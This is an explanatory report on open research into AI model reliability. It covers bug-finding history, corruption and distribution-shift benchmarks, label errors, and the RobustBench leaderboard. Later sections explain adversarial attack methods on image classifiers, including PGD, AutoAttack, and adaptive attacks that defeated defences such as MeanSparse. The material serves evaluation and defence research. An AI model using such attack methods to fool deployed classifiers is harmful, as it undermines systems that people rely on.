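# Open-Source Research Against Errors and Attacks in AI Models: Results and Limits

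## The claim that open research makes AI models more reliable, and how to test it

Open research on the reliability of AI models is the public search for inputs that make models fail and for ways to reduce those failures. University groups, companies, government agencies and volunteers release free testing software, maintain public rankings, hold contests, put whole models online for anyone to download, and report the failures they find. Some failures are ordinary mistakes on a blurred photo or an oddly worded question, while others appear only when someone deliberately causes them. Supporters expect open research to make AI models more reliable, and to do so faster than companies can on their own.

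Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made that case in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, on behalf of LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets for training AI models. The petitioners wanted to keep up the pace of AI research, which others had just proposed slowing, and to change who does the work. They asked for a publicly funded international computing centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with at least 100,000 specialised chips and with its models released as open source. Researchers could then study the training data as well, which they cannot do when a company only lets them send queries to its servers. The petitioners expected that academics and enthusiasts would then get risks "identified and addressed more rapidly and transparently". High-risk experiments would stay in laboratories with graded security levels, as in biology,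 but the results would be public.

A month later, LAION made a similar case to the European Parliament, which was then working on the AI Act. *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023) argues that openness lets researchers and authorities audit a model, spot its risks and work out countermeasures.

This is an empirical claim with several parts. Identifying a risk is different from addressing it, and "more rapidly" requires a comparison, presumably with the same models kept closed. Schuhmann and colleagues offered no measurements on any of this. Their argument rested on a belief that many programmers had held about software for a quarter of a century.

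### Many eyes on software

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux worked. Several thousand part-time programmers around the world were writing the operating system together over the internet, and Raymond had believed that software of that size needed a small central team. His explanation, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. A bug is shallow when someone finds it easy to spot and fix. Testers have different habits and tools, so each new one tests the program in a new way and makes it more likely that a given bug will reach such a person. Testers have to report to a coordinating developer but hardly need to talk to one another, so thousands can work at once. Raymond thought the wasted effort from several people chasing the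 same bug was almost never a problem.

Torvalds offered the correction that the person who finds a bug is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

Sometimes the mechanism works just as Raymond described. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) told a public mailing list that he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processor time on some Linux installations and had traced the cause to a backdoor planted in the compression package xz. One part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release files, so a careful reader of the public code repository would have missed that part. Much of the searching is also automated. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz feeds generated inputs to open-source programs until something breaks, and it has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, according to Kilian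 and Ingram (2026) in *From Finding to Fixing*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the OSS-Fuzz team helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities, or bugs that an attacker could exploit, in eight years.

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the standard counterexample. OpenSSL is a free library that a large part of the web uses to encrypt connections. An unpaid volunteer wrote the faulty code, which went into the library on December 31, 2011. The code made a server echo a short message back to its sender without checking the length the sender had stated. A sender who overstated the length got back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's private memory, which could include passwords and cryptographic keys. Thousands of large companies relied on OpenSSL, yet *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier on Security, 2014)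 reports that nobody reviewed the code after its release. A Google engineer found the flaw in March 2014, and a second team found it independently twelve days later.

The repair was trivial, a single check that a message is as long as stated, but getting it onto the world's servers took longer. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. Operators of the top 500 patched within 48 hours of the announcement, but patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. When the researchers wrote to the operators who had not patched, patching rose by 47%.

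In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Pebblebed, January 2026), Jenny Guanni Qu traced 125,183 Linux kernel bugs to the changes that introduced them. The mean time to discovery was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7. Developers found 31% of the bugs introduced in 2014 within a year, and 69% of those introduced in 2022. The count covers only the fixes tagged with the change that caused the bug, about 28% of the total, so the trend may partly reflect better record-keeping. A developer introduced one of the bugs while fixing something else, and it lasted 19 years because it appeared only after about twenty minutes of a particular test that nobody ran.

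Then in 2026 AI models got very good at finding bugs, and Torvalds's ranking of the two jobs stopped holding. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the limit on progress had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate bugs in open-source software on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 to the programs' maintainers and knew of 629 patches. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, was harsher. It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and noted that the developers of the program curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

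Bad reports take nearly as much work to handle as good ones. OpenSSL says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that its security address went from about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 to as many as 70, and that roughly one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability. Someone with the right expertise still had to deal with the other nine. Duplicate reports have turned out to be a problem too. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* quotes Torvalds calling the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, because different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same bugs.

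### Why a model is harder to mend than a program

Programmers wrote OpenSSL line by line, so when it failed, someone could find the faulty line. An AI model is instead a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. If a model that reads road signs mistakes a snow-covered 30 for an 80, there is no faulty line of code to find. The mistake comes from millions of weights acting together, and the same weights produce the right answers on all the other signs.

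A researcher who downloads a model's weights learns much less from them than a programmer learns from source code. She can run the model, measure it, and calculate how its output responds to each pixel, but she usually cannot find the mistake by reading the weights. Developers usually respond by collecting pictures of snowy signs and training the model further, though sometimes they put a filter around the model instead. Retraining costs money for data and computing, and nobody can confirm the result by inspecting the model. Developers have to test it again on everything, not just snowy signs, because retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Those tests might show that the model now misreads 5% of snowy signs instead of 40%, whereas the check added to OpenSSL closed Heartbleed completely on every server that installed it.

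Raymond's rule had two halves, that someone will see the problem and that the fix will be obvious to someone. The first half might carry over to models quite well. The second looks much shakier. (The code that loads a model and connects it to the internet is ordinary software, and there the rule applies as much or as little as it ever did.)

### Errors, attacks and tests

The snowy 30 is an *ordinary error*, a wrong output that nobody provoked. The snow is a *perturbation*, an accidental or deliberate change to the input that should not change the right answer. Replacing a word in a chatbot question with a synonym is another perturbation. *Robustness* is how well a model keeps giving right or safe outputs despite perturbations or attacks.

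An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker might adjust the pixels in a photo of a stop sign until the model labels it a speed limit sign. The attacker starts with a photo *x* whose correct label is *y* and looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that makes the model's answer *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *y*.

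The limit matters because without it the attacker could paste in a photo of a different sign. It is part of the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. One threat model for the sign reader could describe a vandal who has never seen the weights, may cover a tenth of the sign with stickers, and has one afternoon. Calling a model "robust" means very little without a threat model, since a model that reads a sign correctly despite stickers may still fail when someone shines a projector at the sign.

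How much an attacker knows about a model depends largely on access. With *white-box access*, the attacker can see the model's weights and internal values. For example, a researcher who downloads the sign reader can compute which pixels most affect its output. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, such as by uploading photos to a company's website and noting the labels that come back.

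Tests differ in a similar way. A *static test* is a fixed list of known attacks, such as the same thousand doctored photos for every new version of the sign reader. An *adaptive attack* is designed for the particular defence under test. For example, if the new version blurs each photo before reading it, the attacker looks for alterations that still work after blurring. Passing a static test is weaker evidence that a defence works than withstanding an adaptive attack, and many published defences have passed a static test and then failed against an adaptive attack.

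### Four kinds of openness

"Open" has several meanings in this field, and arguments often switch between them. Open tools are programs that generate perturbations or attacks, which anyone may run on any model they can access. Open test sets and leaderboards let everyone measure with the same inputs and see the ranking. A developer can also release a model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter, perhaps with the training data as well, as LAION wanted. Finally, people who discover a fault can make the finding public.

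Any of these can exist without the others. A student can use a free tool to test a closed commercial model through its public website, find a fault and publish it, while the company's weights stay secret. If the company then repairs the model, that is evidence for open tools and shared findings, but not for or against open weights. A developer can also release weights without publishing any test results. Schuhmann and colleagues asked for open models, open training data and public safety results in one package, so a case that supports one part of their petition may not support the rest. Open weights also give attackers the same white-box access as everyone else, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

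### Four questions to ask of each case

Heartbleed was easy to fix and slow to find, and the bugs that AI models now turn up are quick to find and slow to fix. A single verdict of "it worked" or "it didn't" would hide that difference. Four separate questions bring it out:

1. Did anyone find the fault?
2. Did the report reach someone who could act on it?
3. Did that person or company fix the fault?
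4. Did the fix reach the systems in use, and does it hold against new attacks?

Suppose a company sells a model that reads handwritten postcodes for sorting machines. A student runs a free testing tool on it and finds that it misreads a 7 with a bar through the stem as a 2 in 30 out of 100 cases. That answers the first question. If she posts this on a blog that nobody at the company reads, the fault remains. Suppose instead that she writes to the company and an engineer answers. The company then trains the model on five thousand barred sevens, and the error rate falls to 2 in 100.

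By the company's own test results this is a success, but 40 of the 100 sorting offices that bought the model never install the new version, and their letters still go astray. In an office that did install it, a clerk comes across barred sevens written in thick felt-tip, and the model misreads a quarter of them. The answers to the first three questions are yes, and the answer to the fourth is mostly no.

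The felt-tip turned up by chance. A fraudster who wanted to misdirect parcels would have searched for something like it, and would search again after the model was next retrained. It is therefore much harder to answer yes to the fourth question for deliberate attacks, and any yes must state the date and threat model it applies to.

The petition's phrase "more rapidly" also makes the claim harder to test. Perhaps customers would have complained about the sevens a month later and the company would have retrained the model anyway, in which case the open tool and the student's letter brought the fix forward by a month. Outsiders can usually find out when a fault was published and when a fix was released, but seldom what the developer already knew.

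## Public test sets for ordinary errors

A public test set is a published collection of fixed inputs with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. If the student with the barred sevens had put her hundred postcodes online with the right answers, every company selling a postcode reader could have run its model on them, and buyers could have compared the results. Such a set makes faults easy to find and compare. Whether it also helps to remove them depends on what developers do with the score, which they can sometimes raise without making the model much more reliable.

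### Fifteen kinds of damage

Researchers have long trained and tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In actual use, cameras shake, work in fog, and compress their pictures badly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how much these problems affect classifiers. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs, which developers keep for testing, after programs have damaged them in 15 ways.

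| Group | Corruptions, with the corruption error of the network ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic stretching 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a picture taken in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light itself, and impulse noise scatters stray coloured pixels. Every corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of each photograph. The final score is an average over all of them. (An attacker would look for the worst change to each image, and the leaderboard RobustBench deals with that case.)

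Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates on the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E*ₛ is the share of photographs a model gets wrong at severity *s*, its corruption error (CE) for one type of damage is

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅ for the model) / (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅ for AlexNet).

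In an invented example for fog, a model gets 30, 36, 44, 50 and 65% of the photographs wrong as the fog thickens, which adds up to 225. AlexNet gets 60, 68, 75, 82 and 90% wrong, which adds up to 375. The model's corruption error for fog is 225/375, or 60%. The *mean corruption error* is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors. The real values for ResNet-50 in the table add up to 1,153, and dividing by 15 gives 76.9. The published figure is 76.7, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the table.

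ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged photographs. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Because a network can do better on damaged photographs simply by being better at recognition overall, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure. The *relative* mean corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, so it counts only the errors that the damage adds. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, so classifiers had become better at recognition in general but hardly any better at coping with damage such as snow.

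Some remedies helped. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in various artistic styles lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. ResNeXt-101, a larger network with a newer design, had a mean corruption error of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1.

A perturbation should leave the right answer unchanged, because otherwise a model that fails has not really made a mistake. The heaviest damage in ImageNet-C does not always meet this condition. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

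### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of these scores are also accurate only if the labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. One of them contains 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand.

Northcutt and colleagues used model predictions to narrow the search for wrong labels. For each item, they compared the given label with a prediction from a model that had not trained on that item. They used these comparisons across a whole dataset to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of categories. A tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". From this they estimated the total share of wrong labels. If the share was 5%, they picked out the 5% of items where the model disagreed most strongly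 with the label. Five paid online workers then looked at each of these items, or at a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

For ImageNet, the model flagged 5,440 of 50,000 photographs and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8%. The error rate averaged 3.3% over the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for the drawings. These rates are lower bounds. When experts spent about a minute per image on a further sample from ImageNet, they found faults in 16% of the labels that the model had not flagged, which brings the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of these extra cases, the photograph fitted two labels equally well.

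Correcting the labels left the order of 34 models essentially unchanged on the full ImageNet set, although people often cite this audit as showing that corrected labels change which model is best. The order changed only among the 1,428 photographs for which the workers agreed on a replacement label. On those, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the labellers' typical mistakes, perhaps because developers had chosen their designs by their scores on those same labels. The selection of the photographs may also have contributed. A ResNet-50 had flagged them, so the subset consists of cases where that network disagreed with the old label, which probably favours networks that resemble it.

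Photographs with correctable labels made up 2.9% of the set. ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 if they made up about 9%, a share that is quite possible in a company's own hastily labelled data.

Northcutt and two colleagues found the label errors, published their findings and put corrected labels online for free. The corrections don't help developers who keep using the old file. ImageNet-C uses the original labels for all 75 versions of each photograph, so small differences between the top models in its ranking are weak evidence that one is better than another.

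### Typos, paraphrases and "None of these"

Language models have a different set of everyday conditions to cope with. People mistype, and they phrase the same question in many ways.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a free program that adds human-like typing mistakes to text. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for that language, drops letters, adds them, and swaps letters typed by different hands. It leaves numbers alone, since changing a number would change the answer. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. With about one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models fell from just over 50% to around 45% on a multiple-choice reading test. On school mathematics problems they fell from about 40% to about 27%, but only with seven typos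 for every ten words, a rate few people would reach. At the lower rate, the models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Zhao and colleagues stress that size does not guarantee robustness, but their figures show that it helps. The average loss in the Gemma family was 9.9% for the smallest model and 3.7% for the largest.

Rewording the questions has a similar effect. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase each of nearly 53,000 questions from six popular multiple-choice tests five times. They kept the answer options in their original order, because some models favour options in certain positions, and gave the questions to 34 models. Scores dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable.

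The stable ranking helps anyone choosing between models, but it was fairly easy to achieve because the models' scores were so far apart. The best of the 34 averaged 87% on the original questions, while the worst six scored 24%, about what guessing among four options gives. It would be more useful to know whether paraphrasing changes the order of the top five, which were within four points of each other. GPT-4o mini was one of those five, and it may have had an advantage over the others because it wrote the paraphrases.

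Changes to the answer options have less consistent effects. *LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models after replacing a wrong option with "None of these". Most models did slightly better on most tests, possibly because they could dismiss that option and had fewer left to consider. But Gemma-2-2B lost about 12% on a set of hard science questions. On a reasoning test with only two or three options, models tended to choose "None of these" or "All of these" regardless of the other options. Character-level noise slightly raised the accuracy of two models. Changes that small in either direction might be due to chance.

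Most of the models in these studies are small, and all are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the percentages are not estimates for those systems. If the pattern in the Gemma family continues, the best current models lose less performance to typos.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can train their models on a public test set, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated this and asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, supplying four others, such as mud spatter on the lens, for use during development. They had good reason to ask, because earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle the others.

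The rule has since become much less effective, even when nobody deliberately breaks it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that developers now train image models on enormous collections scraped from the web, which include many foggy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. A model may therefore score high on ImageNet-C only because it saw similar pictures in training. They could check this because LAION, the non-profit behind the 2023 petition, publishes its training data. They searched one of its collections for pictures like those in ImageNet-C and found them easily. Their check is an example of the benefit that the petition promised from open training data.

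Li and colleagues then built a harder test, with six distortions so odd that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The new test revealed large differences between models that older tests of this kind had missed. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new test, compared with about 10 on the older ones.

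The same experiment is also the best reply to the objection. Nineteen students sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories, with two and a half seconds to look at each, and the best models matched or beat the best students. In earlier comparisons, people had done better. Training on many foggy pictures cannot explain success on pictures whose vertical lines were bent, so at least some of the progress was general.

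Learning from exposure to errors may not deserve to be called cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that models coped better with realistic typos than with random ones, possibly because their training text was full of real typos. That is not a problem for someone who wants a chatbot that understands bad typing. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, quotes researchers who think ImageNet-C is often too harsh because it treats every damaged picture as the first the model has encountered. They argue that a camera stuck in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures, so its software could adapt. For ordinary errors, then, exposure to the right conditions is a real fix, provided that developers know those conditions in advance.

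### A new hospital

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data for natural reasons, such as pictures coming from a new hospital or product reviews from new customers. They warned that methods that work on artificially damaged data may not work on these natural changes. Training on artificially blurred images does help with real blurry photographs, but one method that improved robustness on a standard image set consistently reduced it on satellite pictures.

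Koh and colleagues' hospital dataset has about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to classify each by whether it contains tumour. Half of them do, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Koh and colleagues trained a network on images from three of the hospitals. It classified 93.2% of other images from those three correctly, and 70.3% of images from a hospital not included in the training data. The main difference between hospitals is probably how they stain the tissue.

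Koh and colleagues tested whether the new hospital's images were simply harder. They moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training data, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The network could learn the images but had lacked training examples from that hospital.

The gap of 23 points is not typical, however. Koh and colleagues left out datasets where new conditions did little harm, and they tested on the hospital whose images looked most different. Results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In the task of identifying buildings and land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world was 32.3% on images from later years, and 48.6% when the training data included some of those years.

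Three training methods meant to help with such changes all did worse than ordinary training on the hospital images, scoring 59.5 to 68.4%. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raised the WILDS baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. A new method may therefore beat the published baseline because of better settings.

The original hospital result has held up. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the same type of network, which reached 96.6% on familiar hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on two unfamiliar ones. The researchers could not reach the official download server, so they used a copy that someone had uploaded elsewhere.

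But that method dates from 2020, and developers of tumour detectors now start from large models pretrained on huge numbers of tissue slides. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17*, a web page that collects published results, lists two of these models, UNI at 98.3% and Virchow at 97.1% on the hospital data. If those tests used the original division of hospitals, the gap has almost closed.

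*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) reports that three widely used pathology models, including UNI and Virchow, performed worse on data from outside their training conditions, in tasks such as distinguishing cancer subtypes and predicting gene mutations. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked for the cause in ten public models. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists count as alike. They checked whether the images most like a given image shared its tissue or cancer type, or only its hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews this work, biological similarity outweighed the hospital in only one of the ten models, and only slightly. When the models got a cancer type wrong, the error typically came from the image's similarity to others from the same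 hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Correcting the stain colours and then adjusting the models' internal numbers did not eliminate the loss in performance between hospitals.

A near-perfect score on one famous set of five hospitals therefore did not fully carry over to the next set. The newer public test, PathoROB, covers 34 medical centres and measures how sensitive models are to the hospital a slide came from. Developers have begun to work on this fault. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten models from several developers to reduce it, which the researchers could do only because they had access to the weights. PathoROB takes part of its data from the same collection of lymph-node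 slides as WILDS, so a high score on that part would be weak evidence about a hospital that appears in neither.

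## RobustBench, the public leaderboard for attacked image classifiers

ImageNet-C averages over accidental damage to images, but a score for attacked images has to describe the worst case. The worst case is much harder to measure because nobody can try every possible change to an image.

RobustBench is a public website that has ranked image classifiers by their worst-case performance since 2020. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field needed it because researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, yet it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks. Most entries are for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 test pictures. An ordinary network on the list classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and none of the attacked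 ones.

### Eight steps out of 255

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. In the main ranking, the attacker may change all of these numbers, each by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. This limit is written as *ε* = 8/255 because programs usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

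The limit applies to the largest change to any single value, written ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*. An attacker may move all 3,072 values by eight steps but may not move even one by nine. A smaller ranking instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. An attacker who spread that allowance evenly could move each value by only about 2.3 steps.

To search for a harmful change, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual one is the *loss*, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 90% the loss is 0.11, and at 10% it is 2.30. The attacker's problem is then to

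maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*,

where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss.

### Climbing the loss

The standard method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which in this use actually climbs. It goes as follows:

1. Start from a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. This requires the model's weights.
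3. Move every value by a fixed step, for example 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than eight steps from the original, put it back to exactly eight. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, perhaps ten times.

In symbols, each round replaces *δ* with proj(*δ* + *α* · sign(∇*L*)), where *α* is the step size and ∇*L* is the gradient. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 123 after the random change. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection lowers it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value drops to 126.

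An older attack takes a single large step. It needs less computation but often fails, because the direction that raises the loss at the original picture may no longer raise it by the end of that step.

### Training on attacked pictures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a way of training. Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average loss on the training pictures small. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

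minimise over *θ* the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

The attacker solves for the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer solves for the minimum outside them. In practice, the program attacks each picture in a batch with PGD against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, and moves on to the next batch. It has to generate new attacks each time because the weights keep changing.

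If the true worst loss for a picture were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on it. But PGD finds only a peak in the loss, which may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around single pictures. The final losses were all very similar, so they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone.

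Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked pictures correctly, and they put it online with a public invitation to break it. It became one of the two networks on which researchers usually tested new attacks. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%, a small drop of about two points after years of attempts by specialists to break it.

With a ten-step attack, the method takes about nine times the usual computation per training step, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Large networks benefit from the method more than small ones.

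### Four attacks in a row

*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers can't calculate it exactly for networks of useful size, so they attack the model and count the pictures it still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, and the people who built a defence often choose the attack used to test it.

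Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two common reasons for PGD to fail as a test. Its fixed step size suits some networks and not others, and the gradient of its loss can become zero. For example, a network might give a picture raw scores of 10 for cat, 8 for dog and 5 for deer, which makes the probability of cat about 88%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answer for any picture, but the probability of cat rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks almost unbreakable even though it is no safer than before.

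Their remedy was AutoAttack, a free program that runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before it:

- *APGD with the usual loss* is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, and returns to the best point so far.
- *APGD with a ratio loss* divides the lead of the correct label over the runner-up by the gap between first and third place. In the example that is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4, and it stays 0.4 when all the scores are 1,000 times larger. The version in AutoAttack aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
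- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, which counts as a success if it falls within the limit.
- *Square Attack* does without gradients. It tries random changes to square patches, up to 5,000 times per picture, and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to adjust, so it can't be tuned in a defence's favour. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. For 13 of the classifiers, the difference was over ten percentage points.

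AutoAttack falls between a static test and an adaptive attack because it computes new perturbations for each network but uses the same procedure whatever the defence.

### Rules of entry

Because one procedure cannot handle every design, Croce and colleagues admit only networks that it can test fairly. An entry's gradients must not be zero everywhere, because three of the four attacks rely on them. The entry must give the same answer for the same picture every time, because random behaviour makes the gradient noisy. It also must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture, because calculating a gradient through that step takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. In their experience, defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder to run.

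The rules may well keep out some good ideas. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the ranking and promise to relax the rules once someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

Each entry also needs a public paper, and its developers must share the weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. With permission, the maintainers add the weights to a public collection, which had more than 80 networks when they described it. Before the collection existed, most people tested new attacks on the same two networks and risked tuning the attacks to them.

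Anyone with an attack stronger than AutoAttack may submit it. The leaderboard has one column for a model's AutoAttack score and another for its lowest score under any attack. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside attacks and received too few to evaluate models thoroughly, so Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the minimum test for every model.

RobustBench also flags cases where AutoAttack may overestimate a network's robustness. The gradient attacks use the network's weights and Square Attack doesn't, so the gradient attacks should be stronger. If Square Attack still breaks more than an extra 0.2% of the pictures after they have finished, something is probably wrong with the gradients. One flagged network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.4%.

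### Corrections

The most instructive corrections concern additions to networks that were already on the list. MeanSparse is a step that developers add to a network after adversarial training, without retraining it. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations and correct answers mostly do not. It led the rankings for a while on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

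A later adaptive attack used AutoAttack's own APGD with one change, replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The table gives the results as RobustBench listed them in April 2026, along with an earlier correction to a network with an added differential-equation block. The last column gives the best known score of the same network without the addition.

| Addition | AutoAttack (%) | Best known attack (%) | Without the addition (%) |
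|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

In all four cases the gain disappeared, and the network with the addition scored slightly lower than the one without it. AutoAttack gave a warning for the differential-equation block but not for MeanSparse, where somebody had to study the defence and write an attack for it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents another plug-in that alters a network's internal values and raises its AutoAttack scores. After MeanSparse, it seems wise to wait until this plug-in has been tested with an attack designed against it before believing the gain.

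Scores for plain adversarial training have been far more stable. MALT, an attack Melamed and colleagues published in 2024, lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%.

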